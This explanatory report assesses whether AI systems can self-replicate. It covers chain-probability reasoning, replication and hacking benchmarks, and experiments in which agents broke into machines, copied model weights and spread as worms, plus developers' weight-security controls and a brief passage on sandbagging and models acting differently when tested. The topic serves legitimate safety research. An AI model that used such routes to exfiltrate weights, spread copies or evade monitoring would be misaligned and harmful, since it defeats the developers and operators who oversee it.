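Having several stages gives less protection as the attacker gets better at each one. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of passing each of four stages, it completes all four 6% of the time. At 80% per stage, it succeeds 41% of the time, and at 95%, 81%. A more capable AI model is likely to be better at most stages at once. Jackson and colleagues expect that a model that is good at writing malicious software will also be good at avoiding detection. They add that most current risk models treat such quantities as independent, partly because accounting for correlations is laborious, with ten pairwise correlations for five quantities and forty-five for ten.

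A recent hacking test is at least consistent with stages improving together. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network that had gone through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it with their safeguards against hacking disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra completed eleven before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

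Long chains can produce this kind of jump from none to all. With twenty required steps, an 80% chance of success at each gives about a 1% chance overall, and a 99% chance at each gives 82%. But a single step that the older model could not do at all would produce the same pattern, so the scores don't prove that the chain's length caused the jump.

If success rates at the different stages do rise together, a defender should not count on the attacker failing at some stage. Once the other stages are close to 100%, the chance of completing the chain is roughly the chance of passing the one stage that remains difficult. That difficulty should not depend on the attacker's lack of skill, because skill is improving. A block that depends on who has physical or legal control of a resource may last longer.

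### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying guesses can also make an outcome look much too unlikely. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy in response to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

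Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People forget to make the later probabilities conditional, or adjust them too little. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so is an AI system that has already got its weights out of a well-guarded company. People also overlook alternative routes. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the convention, unnecessary. Finally, people prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so listing enough stages can push the answer towards zero. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

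That goes too far, as several people said at the time. Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work as a bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted more examples of how the method had performed before anybody called it a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and get too high a total by listing many alternative routes. Ten independent routes with only a 20% chance each give a total of 89%.

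Still, multiplying guessed success rates for each stage can give a very different result from testing the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues multiplied stage success rates of between 50% and 100% and estimated an 8.4% chance of completing an attack on a company network. But in tests on a simulated company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six out of ten runs, a rate about seven times as high. Anterola and colleagues leave the discrepancy as an open question and use the test result in their totals.

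The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the stage values come from a ransomware scenario and the test gave the model a fixed way in. Leaving out the 60% for initial access raises the product to 14%, still less than a quarter of the test result. The test had only ten runs, but the usual exact confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%, so chance alone does not explain the gap.

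The same problem affects tests of replication. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates a model's ability to replicate by combining its success rates on separate tasks, such as retrieving weights, copying files between machines and starting the copy. If a tester prepares a fresh starting point for each task, the rates are not conditional on what happened in earlier stages. They might be too high, because a real system would have to continue despite any errors it had made earlier, or too low, for the same reason Silver's were.

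Small disagreements about each stage also compound. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the researcher Nate Soares reviewed Joe Carlsmith's argument for a 5% chance of catastrophe. Soares gave three of its premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

Defenders may not need a reliable total to choose where to defend. Jackson and colleagues observe that two risk models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank countermeasures in the same order. They would want stronger evidence and cautious upper estimates before anyone used such a model to decide that a system is safe. The same pattern appears in the invented example. Lowering the guessed chance of success per try from 50% to 30% cuts the chance of completing the chain in one try per stage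 from 6% to under 1%. But with ten free tries per stage, holding one stage to 1% per try still limits the attacker to about 9%, and a route around that stage still raises the figure to 92%.

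## How well do AI systems perform the separate stages?

A chain calculation needs measured rates of how often AI systems complete each stage. The usual method is a component test, which gives an agent one task at a time from a starting point the tester has prepared. Component tests are fairly safe to run and show where a model gets stuck. Scores have risen fast since 2023, but much more at some stages than at others.

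### METR's pilot in 2023

METR's first evaluation tested four simple agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Kinniment and colleagues had each agent try twelve tasks once. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to rent a server and retrain a small language model on it. A person then judged each of the 48 runs as complete, partly complete or not complete.

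The agents completed nine runs, all on four of the simplest tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included the ones closest to replication. On the task of installing a small, freely available model on a rented server, the best attempt got as far as setting up a large server and downloading some relevant code. On the task of making sure its own harness would restart after a shutdown, the Claude agent guessed where the harness was instead of looking, then tested its work with a command that would have switched the agent off if the real harness had been on that machine.

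Many failures had little to do with the difficulty of the task. The agents repeated failing commands, invented results and blamed the wrong cause when something broke. For one agent, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a loop.

The agents also often failed to open accounts with online services, so METR supplied the accounts for most tasks. Otherwise the same obstacle would have stopped the agents in many tasks, and a single new skill could have raised many scores at once. This is a good reason to test components separately, but it means that most of the scores don't measure whether an agent could have opened an account itself.

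Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication, but warned that the results put no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed only at making it more helpful and less harmful. The pre-release agent could also handle less text at a time, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers thought that further training or a better harness might produce much more competent agents from the same models.

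### RepliBench from 2023 to 2025

The UK AI Security Institute has used RepliBench to compare models released over more than two years. It reports results on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, which cover all four of its domains. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models, which the institute does not name, succeeded more than 60% of the time.

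A model attempts each task ten times, so three successes give it 30% on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. The institute calculates the margin of error from how much the task scores vary. The margin can be wide because there are so few tasks. For example, a model that always succeeded at seven of eleven tasks and always failed at the other four would score 64%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The rise since 2023 is much too large to be noise, but the institute warns against reading much into small differences between models.

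Testers can't let a model open real bank accounts under a false identity or leave copies of itself on strangers' servers, so they use controlled substitutes. In METR's pilot, a person sometimes intercepted an agent's emails and wrote the replies. RepliBench likewise uses simplified tasks in place of dealings with real banks and cloud companies. The institute sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the substitutes are.

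In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models did best at obtaining money and compute, but they struggled to replicate onto that compute and to keep their access to it.

The ranking shows where models lost marks on this particular set of tasks, but it doesn't establish that banks and cloud companies are the weakest defenders. A score depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the skill of the model, and nobody has a common scale for comparing the difficulty of passing an identity check with that of keeping a program running on a server. If the testers simplified the identity check more than the server task, the models would look better at obtaining money for that reason alone.

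The overall score is a poor predictor of whether a model will complete the chain. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, given success at the ones before. With one try at each, it completes all four 13% of the time. If it instead has a 95% chance at two stages and 25% at the other two, the average is still 60%, but the chance of completing all four is under 6%. The same increase in the average therefore raises the chance of completing the chain more when it comes from the weak stages.

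The same difficulty applies to *SOCK* (2025), a smaller benchmark with five tasks that use ordinary command-line programs. It combines the results into one "R-score" for overall self-replication ability and sorts models into a grid of categories. *SOCK* describes its definitions and benchmark as the first of their kind to its authors' knowledge, although RepliBench came out several months earlier.

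### What a score can rule out

Component tests are better at ruling out replication than at showing that a system can do it, so METR chose tasks easier than replication itself. But concluding that a system can't replicate because it fails these tasks depends on conditions that are harder to meet than they seem.

A model's failure at one step rules out replication only if every route includes that step. A model that fails to rent a server might still break into one, so a low score on buying compute rules out little unless the model is also bad at hacking.

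The tester also needs enough attempts. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 5% will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, yet it would succeed at least once 99% of the time if it could make a hundred independent attempts with no penalty for failure. Ten attempts are enough to track a rise in success rate from 5% to 60%, but not to show that a persistent system would fail.

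The UK AI Security Institute says that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them, does not give them as much computing time as possible, and does not always build a harness for the task. The harness can make a large difference. In late 2024, the best outside harnesses raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% compared with the best models in a basic harness. The gap later narrowed.

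A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute found that some models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records from its past tests for models that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none. In a few cases, though, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently, and the institute acknowledges that its monitor could have missed some cases. For now, these findings are a reason for caution about low scores, but they don't show that the published scores are wrong.

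To replicate outside the test, even a high-scoring model would have to complete the steps in order and unnoticed, while coping with delays, costs and the difficulty of making separate systems work together. For these reasons, the institute judged more than a year ago that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real conditions, even though the best of them passed most of the simplified tasks.

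### Hacking scores in 2026

Much of the newer evidence concerns hacking, which is only one part of the route. Hacking is relevant to replication because a system that can break into machines has less need to rent them, and because outside thieves would need the same skill to steal guarded weights.

In every completed run, OpenAI's two Astra models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the UK institute's hardest cyber range to date. In a cyber range, a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on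 Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

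Several conditions limit what follows from this for replication:

- With the safeguards against hacking switched off, the results describe what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.
- The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching it and responding. Nobody tried to remove the intruder, so the test provides no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.
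- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an intruder with a foothold would.
- The models had no internet access. They could not have rented compute or sent a copy of anything to an outside machine.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through.

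The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing the test does not show how much further a model could go. The result is a floor only for hacking, because the test didn't include installing copies or keeping them alive. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that the institute can score breaking in separately from moving around afterwards.

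The lack of defenders was also a problem in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. The institute said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes its reasons: the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy removed much of the doubt about weak defences, but the doubt about human defenders remains.

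A model's apparent ability can also vary greatly with the choice of network. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to finishing the 32 steps of The Last Ones but scored zero on Zero Energy. It adds that when a model fails on a range, testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Component tests reduce this ambiguity because a model is less likely to lose track during a short task.

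The same article says open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the institute's ranges. The institute considers this weaker evidence than its results on shorter tasks because it has fewer ranges. After that delay, the same hacking skill is available in open-weight models, which people can download without stealing anything.

### Have the weak stages improved?

The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several hacking skills, including evasion (avoiding detection). The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on all three sets of tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on tests of a complete attack rose from 27% to 59%. On tasks involving real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the "easy" level and from 17% to 39% at the "hard" level, but neither model solved any at the top level, "elite".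 The older model did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, another sign that testers' difficulty ratings are unreliable for models. The third set consisted of 22 short tasks in evasion and two other skills, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

A copy that cannot stay hidden will have trouble surviving, though evasion and persistence are different. The count of 20 doesn't show how reliably GPT-6 Astra avoided detection, because a task counted after a single success and evasion was only one of the three skills. Irregular's results fit the expectation that hacking skills improve together, but they don't show whether persistence has improved too.

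Models have probably become better at replicating onto compute since RepliBench's 2025 results. Setting up a model on a server is largely software work, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In 2026, Palisade's agents also installed working copies of a model on machines they had hacked, though the model was open-weight and the machines were weakly defended. Neither result is a score on the RepliBench tasks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

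Developers also have less reason to measure replication now that no threshold for it triggers safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic. Hacking skill still gets a rating, and OpenAI counts a model as "critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2 "critical" in the system card, or safety document, it published with the model in November, and that the UK institute thinks its own results support the rating.

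Persistence is the hardest stage to judge from these tests. A tester can check within minutes whether a copy starts. Whether it would survive depends on who is looking for it, what they can see and how long they keep trying, and a test range without defenders includes none of these factors.

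## Can AI systems complete the chain from end to end?

Unlike RepliBench's separate tasks, an end-to-end test requires an agent to complete all the stages under study in order in a single run, continuing from whatever state its earlier steps left behind. At least four groups of researchers have run such tests since early 2025, and in all four cases an AI system set up a working copy of a model on another machine. The tests differ mainly in how hard it was for the agent to get into that machine.

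### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each system was a language model in a harness. It had to create a running copy of itself on a device it already had access to, and the copy had to be able to keep working if the original stopped. The researchers chose open-weight models because a copied harness that still sent its requests to OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched the model off.

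The agents were told to copy themselves but not how to do it. Each trial had four milestones: logging in to the target, transferring the files, starting the model, and starting the harness so that the copy could take instructions. The target had only basic software, so the agent also had to identify and install whatever was missing. Every system got ten trials, and a trial counted as a success only if the new model and the new harness both answered requests.

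Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. With ten trials, the 10% rate reflects a single success, but a gap between one success and seven is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their flagship models on separate replication tasks and concluded that self-replication was still far off. Yet the models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below those flagships in public comparisons. Pan and colleagues suspect that harnesses explain part of the difference, and complain that the companies published too little about theirs. The Fudan task was also easier than the word "self-replication" implies. The agent could log in to the target from the start, and both machines were virtual machines on the same physical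 server. The test covers only the third of the four stages, running copies.

### Adding a break-in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues added a deliberately easy break-in. Each target ran one web application with a single simple flaw and had no web application firewall, rate limiting or intrusion detection. The application also held login details that gave access to the whole machine. Real applications rarely do, so an intruder would normally need extra steps. The instructions named the target, so the agent did not have to find one.

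The researchers recorded how far each run got. The table shows the results for the largest open-weight model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion parameters), during its first break-in and copy.

| Step | Runs that got this far | Share of runs at the previous step | Share of the 47 runs that did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 124 | | |
| Did not refuse | 47 | 38% | 100% |
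| Found the web application | 45 | 96% | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 76% | 72% |
| Logged in to the machine | 31 | 91% | 66% |
| Gained full control of it | 30 | 97% | 64% |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 | 50% | 32% |
| Located the model's files | 12 | 80% | 26% |
| Copied the weights across | 9 | 75% | 19% |
| Working copy answered requests | 9 | 100% | 19% |

Each rate in the third column is conditional on the earlier steps, as the chain formula requires, so multiplying them gives the true overall rate of 9 in 124, or 7%. Excluding refusals, the rate is 9 in 47, or 19%. Air and colleagues use the 19% as their headline figure, which is reasonable for a study of capability because anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals out. The 7% is a better guide to what happens if someone gives the order to the model as its developer released it. Both samples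 are small, and with 47 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

Refusal ended 77 of the 115 failed runs, far more than any technical obstacle did. But it was an inconsistent barrier, as the same model refused none of 114 runs in the second round of the experiment and 327 of 421 in the third.

Of the 47 runs that went ahead, fifteen gained full control of the target but never started the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying. No other step lost more than eleven runs. The researchers had split the work between two agents because one would have run out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so part of the loss at the hand-over comes from the harness. They attributed most of the failures after the hand-over to full contexts and transfers that took too long, rather than to a lack of skill. All nine runs that transferred the weights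 ended in a working copy.

A newer and much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, tended to fail at different steps. Of its 48 runs without a refusal, 28 gained control of the target, and 27 of those copied the weights. Eleven then failed to get the model running, so 16 runs, or 33%, produced a working copy. The hand-over that had stopped half of the larger model's successful break-ins stopped only one here. A defender who had studied only the first table would have expected the wrong step to be the hard one, though the contrast may be partly due to the different harnesses the two models used.

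Models improved quickly between generations, even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor produced four in 31.

### Where the jump from 6% to 81% came from

The press most often repeated this experiment's result for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, ended with a working copy in 6% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. The step-by-step counts, again without refusals, show where the improvement occurred.

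| Step | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights across | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Working copy answered requests | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

All three models could nearly always break in. The targets were too easy to show differences in hacking ability, so the rise from 6% to 81% does not measure progress in hacking. The rise came entirely from models getting better at transferring a very large set of files and running the model they contain on an unfamiliar machine. The best models of 2025 did badly at a similar stage in RepliBench, and this result is the clearest evidence that models have since improved at it.

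OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made no working copies in a combined 132 runs, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, made 12 in 36. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, as saying that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". That seems right, because the models all faced the same target and their success rates can be compared. A single rate would mean little, since the target was built to be weak.

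However, the Claude and GPT models were installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, not themselves, so a working copy had only that model's abilities. If the copy then attacked another machine, it would succeed at Qwen's rate, and the 81% rate would apply only to the first link in the chain.

Some agents downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring the files, although nobody had suggested it. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Because the model was open-weight, even a perfect block on large transfers between the two machines would not have stopped every run.

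### Copies that make copies

To test chain replication, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful copy and launched attacks on a new target from that state. They call each step from one machine to the next a hop. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second (10 of 114), and 6% on the third (6 of the 94 runs in which it did not refuse).

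The copies gained full control more often than the original had, in 94% of second-hop runs and 96% of third-hop runs, against 64% on the first hop. They had more trouble with copying. On the third hop, for example, twelve copies started but only six went on to answer requests. Each hop had a different flaw to exploit, so these results don't show that copies get worse with each generation.

The chance of three successes in a row, with one attempt at each hop, is about 0.1%, but a replicating system would not be limited to one attempt. Its population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before it stops or someone removes it. To average one working copy, a copy would need twelve attempts at the second-hop rate, or sixteen at the third-hop rate. A successful replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take no longer, a copy could make sixteen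 attempts in less than a day.

A replicating AI would also need enough machines to attack. In this experiment, the model was given its targets, and each had the specialised chips and disk space it required, with the weights alone taking up 119 gigabytes. Few servers on the open internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this at scale.

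The researchers did run one chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed its own weights and harness there, and passed on the instructions. The copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, although the researchers had set up each machine so that the name the model was given led to the next target. This run proves that such a chain is possible, but one run is not enough to estimate a success rate. If each hop succeeded 33% of the time, all three would succeed about 4% of the time.

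### A week on a network of 33 machines

A month later, a larger experiment allowed many attempts. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm controlled by an open-weight model small enough to run on one chip. They set up an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and household-type devices, and gave each machine weaknesses common in real company networks. They then released the worm on the network, and ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

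On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It therefore installed itself on about 88% of the machines it had elevated access to, whereas the Qwen model with 122 billion parameters had done so in 30% of its first-hop break-ins. The worm's longest line of descent had seven generations.

Several things could explain the difference. The worm had a week and could revise its approach when an attack failed. Its harness also had its own memory, specialist guidance and tools for installing copies, which made it far more elaborate than the general-purpose harnesses Air and colleagues used. Guan and colleagues argue that small models already reason well enough for this work and mostly lack knowledge, which a harness can supply. If so, a small model's failure in a plain harness is weak evidence that it is safe.

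"Copy" also has a looser meaning here, because only machines with a suitable chip received the model's weights. The others received the worm's program and sent their queries to an infected machine that had the model, so the 20.4 infected machines held fewer than 20.4 working copies of the model. Switching off the few machines with suitable chips would have left the rest without a model to direct them.

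Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so owners can stop them by patching those flaws. This worm had no fixed list, and it used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Patching still helps, but owners who take months to install patches would have less time to do so than before.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment. Their results therefore concern its spread through a vulnerable network and provide little evidence about whether it could have survived if people had been looking for it. They also withheld design details that might help somebody build another worm.

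### Cheap devices and a forecast for small models

If replication requires servers with expensive chips, the number of possible targets is limited. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers questioned that limit. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether a small model could run on insecure household electronics such as smart ovens and television boxes. Some news reports conflated the separate parts of their work.

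For the hardware part, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on them. The model's 26 billion parameters were too many for any one box, so each box held a piece. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day for the whole group. An agent that needs hundreds of steps to finish a task could use those up quickly. The researchers had connected the boxes themselves, and nothing spread from one to another. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

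Smaller models are faster but less reliable. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, and it generated about 13 tokens a second. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the two it failed, it issued a command to switch on a light that was not on the list of devices it was allowed to control. This was one evening's test on one machine, but an agent that makes such mistakes in short household tasks is unlikely to complete a long chain of steps.

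*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the replication test used a different set of machines, eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The team planted an AI worm on one of them, and it had to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed all the steps. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

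Zhou and Freeman call these results an upper bound because they left the machines open, with no password or login. A real worm could fail to get in, which would lower its success rate. The bound applies only to the models and harness they tested, and a better model could exceed it.

When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

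The researchers then measured how fast small open-weight models had improved and estimated that, at the same pace, these models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They said small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports a warning that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of the year. However, the researchers forecast only that small models would by then reach the level needed to pass the simplified test, in which they don't have to break in. According to Saxton, the researchers also state plainly that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist.

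The forecast's deadline, the end of December 2026, has not yet passed. One reason to take the forecast seriously is that a model below 30 billion parameters had already completed a whole chain in May, when Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across the four rented machines. This does not settle the forecast, because those machines had powerful chips and ordinary server software, which makes installing a model much easier than on a television box. But it does show that whether small models can replicate yet depends on the machines they have to replicate to.

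Critics objected to the experiment as much as to the date. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were told to spread, and that the targets could be accessed without a login. Telling the programs to spread is not a flaw in a test of whether they can spread, as opposed to whether they would do so unprompted. The lack of a login is a limitation, though the researchers had disclosed it.

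A more damaging complaint, reported in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), is that the controlling model did not run on the target devices. If so, the test resembles the runs in which Claude installed copies of Qwen, where a capable model directed the work from a safe place and left a weaker one behind. Whoever ran the controlling model could have stopped the spread by switching it off. The danger that Zhou and Freeman describe, a replicator with no central off switch, requires the small models on the devices to direct the spread themselves, and those models could not yet complete the chain.

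Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Attackers have targeted insecure television boxes before, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. An AI worm would add the ability to work out how to run on a device it had not encountered before.

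The spread would be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing interfered, growing from one device to two million would take about nine weeks. Even then, Stanciuc reports, a network the size of Kimwolf would have only about the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips could run a few copies of a large model if they were in one building, but the same power is much less useful scattered over two million slow devices, so such a replicator would be more of a lasting nuisance than a rival to a data centre.

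### Stages that no run has included

The best results of the four tests look similar until one compares what the agent had to do for them.

| Test | How the agent got into the target | What it installed there | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | It already had access | Its own weights and harness | 70% of ten trials |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | It broke in through one easy flaw | Its own weights and harness | 33% of 48 runs |
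| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT | It broke in through one easy flaw | Another model's weights and harness | 81% of 36 runs |
| Guan and colleagues | It broke in through common weaknesses | The worm, with its model where the machine had a suitable chip | 62% of 33 machines, on average |
| Zhou and Freeman | The machines needed no login | The worm and a working model | All eight machines in four of five trials |

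These results show that AI systems can already replicate under some conditions. When the weights are accessible and the targets are vulnerable, several models can complete the middle stages of the chain without human help, and some of their copies can do the same.

None of the four tests included well-defended targets. OpenAI's Astra models have since broken into a hardened but unstaffed network, but they did not have to install a copy of anything there. A system that can break into a hardened network and can install a copy might still fail when it has to do both in one run, as the small models in Anthropic's test did with easier steps.

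No agent in the tests had to take weights from a developer that was guarding them. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained its own files, it might have had trouble finding somewhere to run them. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan. At the same storage per parameter as the Qwen model in the funnel, a model of that size would take up nearly 5 terabytes, about forty times as much as Qwen. If each chip holds 100 gigabytes, a single copy would need about fifty chips working together, so a server with one or two could not run it. The tests therefore measured stealing server space for an open-weight model, which is a very different and easier task than moving a frontier model to new hardware.

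The agents also did not have to earn money, open an account or pay a bill, so these experiments provide no evidence about a system that has to rent its compute.

Survival was tested least. The researchers controlled every machine and could delete the copies at any time. When Air and colleagues ended the experiment, the last copy in the chain across three continents was still working and could have attacked another target.

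## Can a developer stop the weights from leaving?

A thief, or the model itself, would probably have to get a terabyte or more of data past the developer's defences to take a frontier model's weights. The developer has advantages at this stage that no defender has later in the chain. It decides who may log in, it can watch the traffic, and it knows which files it has to protect.

### How the protections work

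Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) mentions more than 100 security controls for model weights. The company's February 2026 risk report describes ten of them.

Several of the ten limit how many people and programs have access. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Employees' computers run only software from an approved list, which can stop a malicious program from running however it arrived. Staff log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal through a fake login page than a password. Privileged cloud logins expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own computer.

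Access to the weights also requires approval from a second employee. Suppose one employee in a hundred would approve a bad request, through dishonesty or carelessness. If the two people decide independently, the chance that both approve it is one in 10,000. The benefit is smaller if the second person approves out of habit. Anthropic noticed this problem among employees who review commands before its coding agent runs them. Nearly all the commands are harmless, and the reviewers have become less careful. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer, which should help.

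Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI says it encrypts its weights in storage and while they move between machines. But a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and on an ordinary machine, anyone with full control could then read them. Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, and a separate server releases the key only after the chip proves which software it is running. This check could also hinder an unauthorised run inside the company, because only approved software would get the key. Anthropic's ten controls do not include confidential computing, though the list is only a selection.

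The remaining protection relies on the size of the files. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments where its weights are kept, so copying the weights either takes a long time or creates unusual traffic that security systems can block. In 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and wanted to lower them until stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems.

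### What a cap on outgoing data achieves

If a model's weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and a cap lets only ten gigabytes leave each day, copying the weights out takes 100 days. The table compares this with a looser cap and an ordinary fast connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Copied after one hour | Copied after eleven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigabit per second, no daily cap | 2.2 hours | 45% | All of it |
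| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 0.4% | All of it |
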